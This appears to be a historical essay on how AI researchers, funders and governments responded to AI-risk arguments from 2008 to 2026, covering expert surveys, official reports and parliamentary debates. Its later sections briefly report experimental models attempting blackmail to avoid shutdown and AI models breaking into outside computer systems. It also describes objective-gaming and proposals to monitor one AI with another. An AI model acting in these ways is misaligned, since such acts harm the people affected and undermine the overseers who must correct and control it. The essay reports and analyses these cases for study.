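In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of AAAI (by then renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. AAAI asked them to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines, and mentioned the ideas of Good and Vinge.

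Publicity from futurists helped prompt the panel of leading researchers, but it also made the question they examined sound religious. In the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that AI researchers would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati". He also compared the futurists' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

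The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of moving genes between organisms. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), warned against comparing the two meetings too closely. The biologists had paused some of their experiments because a powerful new technique was spreading fast, while AI researchers openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing" given past hopes.

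The panel divided its work among three subgroups:

- *Pace, concerns and control*, under David McAllester, examined popular hopes and fears about the distant future.
- *Shorter-term challenges*, under Milind Tambe, considered privacy, machines that could explain their reasoning, and criminals who might use AI to study their victims.
- *Ethical and legal issues*, under David Waltz, asked who should be liable for an autonomous system's costly mistakes, and how people would react to machines that seemed to have feelings.

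The panel's best-known conclusion was the "overall skepticism" that Horvitz and Selman reported about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that discussed control suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

The interim report does not contain that explanation. The closest it comes is a remark about disappointing progress, which is a good reason to expect superhuman machines to arrive later but doesn't show that people could control them. AAAI's page on the study lists only one report, so the panel may never have published its full reasoning.

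Horvitz and Selman also treated hopes and fears as versions of the same mistake. They named Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view and traced the fear of losing control to popular novels and films. They wrote that the panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but they mentioned neither Bostrom nor Omohundro, who had both argued by then that a machine could be dangerous without the malice of a film robot. This is some of the clearest evidence that leading AI researchers regarded the warning as part of futurism.

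Some members of the panel still recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely, distinguish its possible forms, and find out how likely and how risky each was. The panel as a whole saw value in better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Yudkowsky and colleagues asked for similar research the following year.

At least one important member was much less sceptical than the summary suggests. McAllester, whose subgroup had examined the question of control, discussed it that summer with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. He would not commit to a date for the singularity, but said it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected that people would first converse easily with computers, and that a machine that repeatedly improved itself would come later. Fortnow disagreed because he believed people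 think in ways computers never can.

The panel's message was also hard to communicate. Horvitz, Selman and six other members presented their findings in a one-hour session at an international AI conference on 15 July 2009, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*. Ten days later the New York Times ran its article under a headline suggesting that the scientists were worried about being outsmarted, although it reported in the text that they generally discounted superintelligence. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told the paper that he had gone to Asilomar thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He came away wanting to speak out more, especially about how much personal data companies and governments were collecting.

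### Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute also failed to convince some people who cared about human extinction and had no stake in AI research. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend the institute to donors. He had read a large share of its published arguments, liked Yudkowsky's writing, and thought that reducing the risk of extinction was a promising cause. He had three main objections:

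- The institute wanted to design a superhuman machine with reliably benevolent goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such a machine above 90%, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory before switching the machine on.
- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent", which acts to achieve a goal. Karnofsky thought that it could be a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the decision to the driver.
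- The institute's picture of the future was too specific. Less general AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory of safe goals from 2012 would be useless.

Karnofsky mentioned doubts about whether AGI was close enough to matter, but he did not rely on them. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if these and a few other familiar doubts had been the only objections.

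The institute's supporters had cited Thiel and Kurzweil as endorsers, but this did not impress Karnofsky either. He had watched both men speak at Singularity Summits and suspected that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation, and Kurzweil trusted transparency and strong institutions to keep technology safe. Karnofsky also criticised the institute for publishing little research and for losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He rejected the argument that donors should give even if the institute had only a tiny chance of being right, and noted that the institute's leading figures rejected that argument too.

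Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and said the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organisation's past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments below *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he took over. Most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

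Yudkowsky, defending the institute's view of tools, replied that a badly designed tool could go wrong in much the same way as a badly designed agent, though he did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer. A system administrator made the more practical objection that he often wrote a program to answer a question and, once it had proved reliable, let it act without asking him. AI companies have since done something similar with chatbots, which began by answering questions and can now carry out long tasks. Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could start as a tool, but he underestimated how much people would want it to act for them.

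Some people in the industry had already taken the institute seriously despite its reputation. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had told a conference that developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Karnofsky also remained interested in extinction risks. The GiveWell project through which he planned to investigate them became Open Philanthropy, later one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

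### The polls of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom tried to survey a wider range of experts. In their main question, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They chose this term over "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because they feared that respondents would associate those words with particular groups, and the survey along with them.

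| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for even odds of such a machine | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
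| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The combined results are the least useful because about two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped organise. People who go to a conference on AGI probably expect it sooner than most. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that such machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, compared with 21% among the most cited authors.

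Sceptics may also have been less willing to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not answered, but only three replied, too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to respond.

The answers from the most cited authors still show that at least some of the field's most established researchers took the possibility seriously, although a handful of very worried people could have raised the average to 8%. That average is also compatible with the AAAI panel's conclusion. A researcher who gives catastrophe an 8% chance thinks it unlikely and may well be "skeptical" of it, even though that is a much higher risk than most people would accept when boarding a plane.

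### Russell, Puerto Rico and the open letter

In 2014 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had co-written the standard AI textbook, began publicly making the case for concern about AI. That May he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Their language was as dramatic as most futurists', but readers could not easily dismiss Russell as an outsider.

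Later that year he explained the danger in terms familiar to any AI researcher. Many AI programs search for the plan that scores best on some objective. If the objective people specify leaves out something they care about, the program may push it to an extreme to raise the score. For example, a program that schedules deliveries and is scored only on speed may tell drivers to skip their breaks and ignore speed limits, because neither lowers its score. A more capable program would find more extreme plans and would be harder to correct.

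Russell's argument is close to what Wiener had written in 1960, and it overlaps with Bostrom's. But it does not depend on a predicted date, a singularity or a conscious machine, and researchers had already seen programs exploit badly chosen objectives on a small scale.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, company founders, economists and lawyers together with several of the people who had been warning about AI. The conference programme, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), shows that the organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. Researchers could therefore take the danger seriously without the press reporting what they said. Horvitz, Selman, Russell and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind helped to plan the meeting.

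Five people in the 2009 Asilomar group photograph also appear in the one from Puerto Rico: Selman, Mitchell, Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich and David Parkes. On the afternoon of 4 January, Selman spoke alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Vinge and Yudkowsky on the discussion panel. The researchers discussed the subject without needing to exclude the futurists first.

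In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for that talk, Selman looked back at the AAAI panel. He recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. He wrote that the warnings had come from outside AI and that members had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating.

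Selman thought the main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply information about the machine's surroundings. Selman said that even Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race in 2005, had driven around "blind". Once programs could recognise images and speech, researchers could connect them to these older methods. Much of the improvement came from neural networks, and Selman admitted that the field had not predicted their success.

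By Selman's account, researchers changed their minds more because of evidence than because of argument. But this is one participant's recollection, in a few lines of notes, and Selman was by then an advocate for AI safety research. He gave no figures for how many colleagues had changed their views. The interim report supports part of his account, since he and Horvitz wrote in 2009 that non-experts felt an urgency about AI that researchers did not share. As examples, they mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

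Selman also saw no agreement about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain dangerous experiments inside laboratories. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, he suggested, but they could hardly restrict face recognition or self-driving technology. He preferred building safeguards into AI systems, such as limits that engineers could prove a program would respect, or a second AI program to monitor the first.

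Participants at the conference circulated a statement titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: an Open Letter* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes helped write it, according to Ju (2015). The letter called for more research on making AI reliable and useful to society, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It described the end of disease and poverty as "not unfathomable". It did not mention extinction or predict when machines would match people.

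The letter therefore repeated the futurists' promise of large benefits but left out their dates and softened their warning to a mention of "pitfalls". Thousands of people signed it, including many prominent AI researchers. People could sign whether they worried about superintelligence or only wanted safer self-driving cars, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many researchers feared a catastrophe. But the letter made it more respectable for researchers to say that AI safety deserved work, and Musk's $10 million donation gave academics funding for it.

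The subject soon reached ordinary scientific meetings. At a March 2015 session of the American Physical Society (2015), Russell gave an invited talk and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI gave another, on how to make smarter-than-human intelligence beneficial. The following February, Selman and Francesca Rossi, who had both helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, ran a symposium at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The symposium's description, in AAAS's *Emergence of Intelligent Machines*, lists superhuman intelligence alongside jobs and machine ethics.

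### Researchers who still objected

Andrew Ng, who had attended the 2009 meeting at Asilomar, was not persuaded. In 2015, as chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem was too distant to work on productively, and that talking about it distracted people from nearer problems such as job losses.

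Ng's comparison is persuasive only if there will be plenty of time to prepare once the danger is close. Nobody needs to plan for crowding on Mars today because settlers would have many years to notice it, but people might have much less time to notice that a superhuman machine had the wrong goals. Russell later replied that AI researchers were behaving more like people who planned to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ng's point about productivity was stronger, because safety researchers in 2015 did not know what kind of program would lead to AGI, and some of the theory they wrote then has had little use since.

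Oren Etzioni, another member of the AAAI panel, argued in a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. His main evidence was a survey of senior AAAI members, most of whom thought that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. But the survey covered when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, so a researcher who feared superintelligence but expected it in 2050 would have counted as unconcerned. Like some futurists who had warned about AI, Etzioni relied on a forecast to make his case about its danger.

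### Surveys since 2016

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences about both subjects in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the results. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

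| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of such machines | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | Want society to give safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

The survey gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome. The median probability of such an outcome was 5% in all three years, although the expected date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Support for safety research rose mostly before that shift, when the expected date was hardly changing. Researchers' views about the danger and what to do about it did not simply follow their forecasts.

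When the response rate is low, worried people may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to doubt that this explains the 5% figure. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. In 2019, another team surveyed 2,652 authors from the same field, and the 524 who replied gave a lower median of 2%.

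The dates are much less reliable, and evidently depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked one random group of respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and another when they would be able to do every occupation. The first group gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 and the second by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Respondents who named a year for a given probability also expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave a probability for a given year.

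These surveys cannot confirm that many researchers changed their minds between 2009 and 2015, because nobody had asked a similar group the same questions earlier. They show that the panel's "overall skepticism" was not typical of machine-learning authors by 2016. The median respondent gave about an even chance that one version of the intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In that version, AI takes over most research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was the same in 2022 and 2023.

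Some of the earlier attitude has survived. In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem that Russell described very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. This resembles Selman's description of the 2009 panel, which wanted careful study without urgency. 55% said that other people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, a view that researchers could hold while still considering extinction a real possibility.

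AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on the 2023 figures. It also describes a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI had solved some of these problems by late 2026. Experts who avoid the futurists' early dates can also err by predicting dates that are far too late.

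## How governments responded from 2014 to 2026

The American government had touched on superhuman AI in 2003 and 2007, both times as a possible product of nanotechnology. In 2016 the White House considered it as a question about AI. Officials held five public workshops, asked for written comments and received 161. They published their conclusions on 12 October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

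### The White House report of 2016

The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, described the intelligence explosion fairly and acknowledged that the worst outcome was human extinction. It still concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its argument had three steps:

1. Private-sector experts agreed that AGI was at least decades away. In the cover letter, two of President Obama's senior science and technology officials called it "very unlikely" within 20 years.
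2. AI had a "long history of excessive optimism". A footnote cited Herbert Simon's 1957 chess prediction and early claims about machine translation, which had become usable only in the previous few years.
3. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified.

The council's own evidence does not support a phrase as strong as "very unlikely". The footnote about optimism also says that expert estimates of when AGI would arrive began at 2030, then only 14 years away. The council cited a survey in which half the researchers gave human-level AI at least even odds by 2040. Those researchers would presumably have given it a fair chance by 2036, when the council's 20-year forecast ends. Ten of those years have now passed, and the forecast looks much less likely to hold than it did.

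Experts had indeed been too optimistic in the past, but the council based its argument on only that half of the record. Computers did eventually win at chess and translate languages, so both examples show forecasters expecting success too early. The council also noted that progress since about 2010 had been faster than experts expected. On a popular test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. Experts who have been wrong in both directions should give a wide range of dates rather than a late one. In the same footnote, the council also gave a sounder warning, that people should not assume a program is generally intelligent because it does one task well.

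The third step would matter most if it were right, because officials could then ignore the argument about dates. The council was right about the first measures a government should take, but wrong about the slow ones. If officials had known in 2016 that AGI would arrive in 2030, they would have hired experts and funded safety research, just as they should have done for a machine expected in 2070. But they would also have needed to start work on testing laws and perhaps a treaty, which can take many years to agree.

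It also argued that the best way to prepare for larger problems was to deal with existing ones in security, privacy and safety. This is plausible for faults that engineers can already study on a small scale, but less convincing for the deceptive machine Bostrom described.

The council still recommended investing in research on AI's longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, and wrote that it was prudent to give "some attention" to harmful superintelligence.

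Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. He thought general AI was "still a reasonably long way away" and wanted benchmarks that would show it approaching, so that a later generation could "see it coming and figure it out". But researchers at the workshops disagreed about what the benchmarks should be. Some suggested a single method that replaced many specialised ones, and others a program that could apply what it had learned to new tasks. Others suggested a robot that could do all the housework as well as a person, but a government relying on that benchmark would have paid little attention to language models.

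### How experts replied

People on opposite sides of the argument about AI risk liked the report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* calls the result "very promising" because the council had acknowledged the debate and backed long-term research. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, praised the report in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) because it "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity". He thought progress towards AGI had been disappointing and saw no sign of improvement.

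The council's doubts could have come from the written comments, which MIRI excerpted. AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, complained of "waves of exaggerated optimism and pessimism" and warned that disappointment could cause a backlash against AI research and slow innovation. The group had an interest in avoiding another AI winter, but its fear was reasonable given the field's history.

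AAAI also said that AI safety research was urgently needed, and that losing control of AI was no different from losing control of other autonomous systems. Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics: supervising programs when human feedback is scarce, making sure people can interrupt them, stopping them from taking their objectives too literally, and teaching them what people want. None of this work depends on a forecast, so AAAI and Bostrom could disagree about superintelligence and still ask for much of the same research.

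Some objections did not address the argument for AI risk. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, for example, wrote that fears of rogue AI depended on machines becoming conscious, but neither Bostrom nor Russell had assumed that they would.

Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that the council had likened AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He suspected that officials knew this and had played it down to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence.

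### The British committees of 2016 and 2018

The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on the same day as the White House report. The committee mentioned AI's history of optimism followed by "setbacks" in a single sentence and drew no conclusion from it. On superintelligence, it reported continuing debate about whether general AI was possible and when it might arrive. It then quoted a 2014 article by Russell and three physicists, who wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever".

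The committee based its recommendations mainly on what AI could do at the time. It described existing systems as narrow and concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations". But it observed that policymakers tend to examine new technologies "too late in the day". It wanted a permanent commission to study AI's ethical and legal effects and advise on any limits to its development. The acting chair, Tania Mathias, told UKTN (2016), a technology news site, that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact".

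British ministers were slow to act on AI of any kind. The committee began its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. In March 2015 ministers promised a council to lead work on robotics, but it still did not exist 18 months later. Distrust of futurists can hardly explain delays over factory robots and digital skills.

Several research institutes, including Bostrom's, had asked the MPs for a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryo research from 1982 to 1984. In 2018 the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee also recommended Warnock's approach. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the committee, said in January 2026 that "sadly it has not been followed", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

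Warnock's commission is a useful precedent because it proposed a rule before scientists needed one. It recommended banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old, at a time when embryos survived in the laboratory for only about two days. The commission did not have to predict when scientists would be able to keep embryos alive that long. However, an embryo's age is easy to measure, and there is no equally simple way to measure how close a machine is to superintelligence.

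### The reversal of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, warnings that had circulated among specialists reached heads of government within months. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes the sequence. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, then published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament.

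That November, Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending countries signed a declaration on AI risk. The British government also launched the AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems. The declaration, quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing, described AI's capabilities as "not fully understood" and hard to predict. It called work on the risks "especially urgent" because the technology was changing quickly and its course was uncertain. The governments at Bletchley saw the lack of knowledge as a reason to act quickly, whereas the National Research Council had considered it grounds for leaving superhuman AI alone in 2006.

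In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median estimate of the danger was the same in 2023 as in 2016, so the typical researcher had apparently not become more worried. But ministers could now try a capable AI system for themselves, and some of the field's most respected scientists had signed the statement warning of the danger. Neither the release of ChatGPT nor the statement had anything to do with whether earlier forecasts had come true, and the two came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered more.

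Bareis and colleagues think governments gave the extinction argument too much weight. They reviewed 81 academic papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support, including some that defined dangerous AI by its consciousness. They argue that such speculation distracts regulators from present harms and from the power of large technology companies. Their criticism of the papers they read is fair, but they considered only articles in two academic databases, which leaves out books such as *Superintelligence*. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with helping to bring extinction risk into American policymaking. This is strange, since Andreessen has publicly ridiculed the idea and Vance has told other governments to worry less about AI safety.

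### The return to opportunity and competition

The mood in Britain began to change within three months of the summit. In early 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. According to SCL, a British association for technology law, the committee called fears about existential risk exaggerated and wanted more attention to more immediate dangers, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The committee also worried that Britain would fall behind its competitors and come to depend on foreign companies.

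Although the committee called the fears exaggerated, it thought catastrophe was possible and pointed out that there were no reliable early warning signs. On safety testing, it wanted stricter rules than the government that had hosted the summit. It recommended mandatory tests for high-risk models, whereas the institute founded at Bletchley relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. By January 2026 it had published neither a draft law nor a consultation. In February 2025 the government renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute. That July the Trump administration published an AI plan that, in the words of GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, treated winning the AI race as "a national security and economic imperative".

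Competition had become the main argument against strict rules. A minister who remembers failed predictions may doubt that AI will become very powerful, but one who fears losing a race expects it to, and may accept the researchers' warnings and still refuse to slow down.

### MI5 and the House of Lords

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, listed AI that might escape human control as a possible future threat. In remarks reproduced by the House of Lords Library, he said he would speak carefully because of "the risk of hype and scaremongering", and was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios". But he also said it would be "reckless to ignore" the potential for harm as AI's capabilities continued to grow. McCallum gave no date, and he treated the history of exaggeration as a reason to use moderate language rather than to wait.

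The Lords debated his warning on 8 January 2026, and most speakers relied on expert authority. Lord Goldsmith argued that the scientists and company heads who had signed the extinction statement could not be dismissed as Luddites. Baroness Cass said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried" (Hansard, 2026). Deferring to experts is a sensible starting point for people who cannot check a claim, though executives also have products to sell.

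The speeches were not entirely independent. ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to ban the development of superintelligence, had helped Lord Fairfax prepare the opening speech and briefed at least one other speaker. Baroness Cass dropped some of her quotations because other peers had already used them.

Baroness Bennett was an exception. She said there was "a great deal of hype" about AGI and that a growing number of experts doubted language models could reach it without some kind of body. She then spent most of her time on a different danger, that AI systems could lose the electricity and data they depend on.

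On 29 January Lord Hunt asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. The peers who opposed this mostly accepted that the danger was serious. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would not agree. Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would go ahead anyway, since superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. His claim about hiding it is doubtful for the systems of 2026. As Lord Goldsmith had pointed out in the earlier debate, the most advanced ones need scarce chips and enormous data centres, which governments could monitor.

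Peers also cited evidence of what AI could already do, though they did not always give its source. The Bishop of Hereford said that experimental systems had threatened their programmers with blackmail to avoid being switched off. The best-known examples come from fictional workplace scenarios that researchers designed to pressure the models. They show that models can attempt blackmail, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

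Lord Strasburger said that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey had given at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. This fits the answers to one narrowly worded question in the AI Impacts survey, about people failing to control AI. The median answer to that question was 10%, compared with 5% for the survey's more general question.

Ministers replied mainly by stressing uncertainty. Baroness Lloyd said on 26 January, as Hansard records, that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it. She also said the AI Security Institute had found that AI's capabilities had risen sharply over the previous 18 months. The government would keep testing models, fund £15 million of research on keeping AI under control, and leave most regulation to each industry's existing regulators. Lord Clement-Jones objected that regulating how people use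 a machine cannot work once the machine is more intelligent than its regulators. The minister did not answer this directly.

An exchange on 3 February (Hansard, 2026) shows how easily a forecast can change as people repeat it. Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, for the government, replied that there was considerable debate and that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. She thanked him for indicating that it was "expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years". A few minutes later, before asking how small British AI firms could win more government contracts, Lord Ranger equated AGI with "the singularity" and said that most experts predicted it between 2040 and 2045, "if at all".

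Neither peer gave a source for these dates. Lord Ranger's range ends in the year Kurzweil predicted for the Singularity and does not match the AI Impacts surveys.

Pressure on the government continued through the year. In July, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that politicians in London increasingly thought it should be. A former British defence secretary, writing for RUSI, a defence research institute, compared the scale of the threat from superintelligence to that of nuclear war.

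### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

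Basu presents the accord as the US government's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. AI models had broken into outside computer systems. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into such systems. After Jesse Gelsinger's death, gene therapy regulators could use existing law to demand missing reports. The accord gives the government no comparable power, although it allows for future laws.

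The reasons that officials and politicians gave changed considerably over the decade:

| Document or debate | Main reasons | Position |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Past hype, present capability and expert opinion | Little effect on current policy, but fund long-term research |
| Commons committee, 2016 | Present capability | Too soon for general rules, but set up a commission |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Fast-growing capability that nobody fully understands | Study the risks urgently |
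| Lords committee, 2024 | Nearer risks and foreign competition | Promote AI, but test high-risk models |
| MI5 director general, 2025 | Growing capability | Prepare now, without exaggeration |
| Peers seeking a moratorium, 2026 | Expert authority | Stop the development of superintelligence |
| White House accord, 2026 | Recent safety failures | Companies should police themselves |

Past hype was a main reason for discounting AI risk arguments only in the 2016 White House report. The council would probably have reached the same conclusion if Simon had never made a prediction, because the weakness of existing AI and the opinion of most experts also supported it. Officials may have had doubts about futurists that they did not write down.

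The companies and the president's advisers immediately disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". In federal documents, the term now covers all AI, including spam filters, so officials will need another name for what Bostrom called superintelligence.

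## Other explanations for the slow response

Futurists were the loudest advocates of the AI risk argument between 2000 and 2012, and few researchers or officials examined it in those years. The futurists may have discouraged them, but at least four other explanations fit much of the same history. AI may have been too weak for the danger to seem pressing. The argument may have given researchers nothing technical to work on. Researchers and companies had careers and profits to protect. The futurists may have helped on balance, by recruiting the donors, founders and researchers who built the field.

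These explanations imply different things about when attention should have risen and who should have changed their minds first.

| Explanation | When attention should rise | Who should change first |
|---|---|---|
| Futurist rhetoric put people off | When respected scientists restate the argument without dates, even if AI has not improved | Researchers who had objected to the messengers |
| AI was too weak | After striking results, as in 2012 and 2022 | People who see the results for themselves |
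| There was no technical work | When someone publishes problems to solve, as in 2016 | Young researchers looking for topics |
| People protected careers and profits | When grants and jobs appear | People with little to lose, and industry last |
| The rhetoric helped | Early, before much evidence exists | People already interested in futurism |

### How safety research grew

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute accounted for almost all the spending in 2014. In 2016, more than 50 organisations had programmes.

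| Year | Estimated spending | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Puerto Rico conference and open letter |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI |
| 2024 | $111.2 million | Second full year after ChatGPT's release |

The 2024 figure comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which counts grants from the main funders but leaves out what companies spent on their own safety teams. Funding has since grown substantially. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The two estimates cover different sets of grants, so the size of the latest increase is uncertain.

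Publications rose at about the same time. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers in the field and found a significant increase from 2015. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts preprints by topic for later years. Preprints on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Those on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The second increase is a poor measure of concern over AI risk, because companies adopted the method as a standard way to make chatbots useful.

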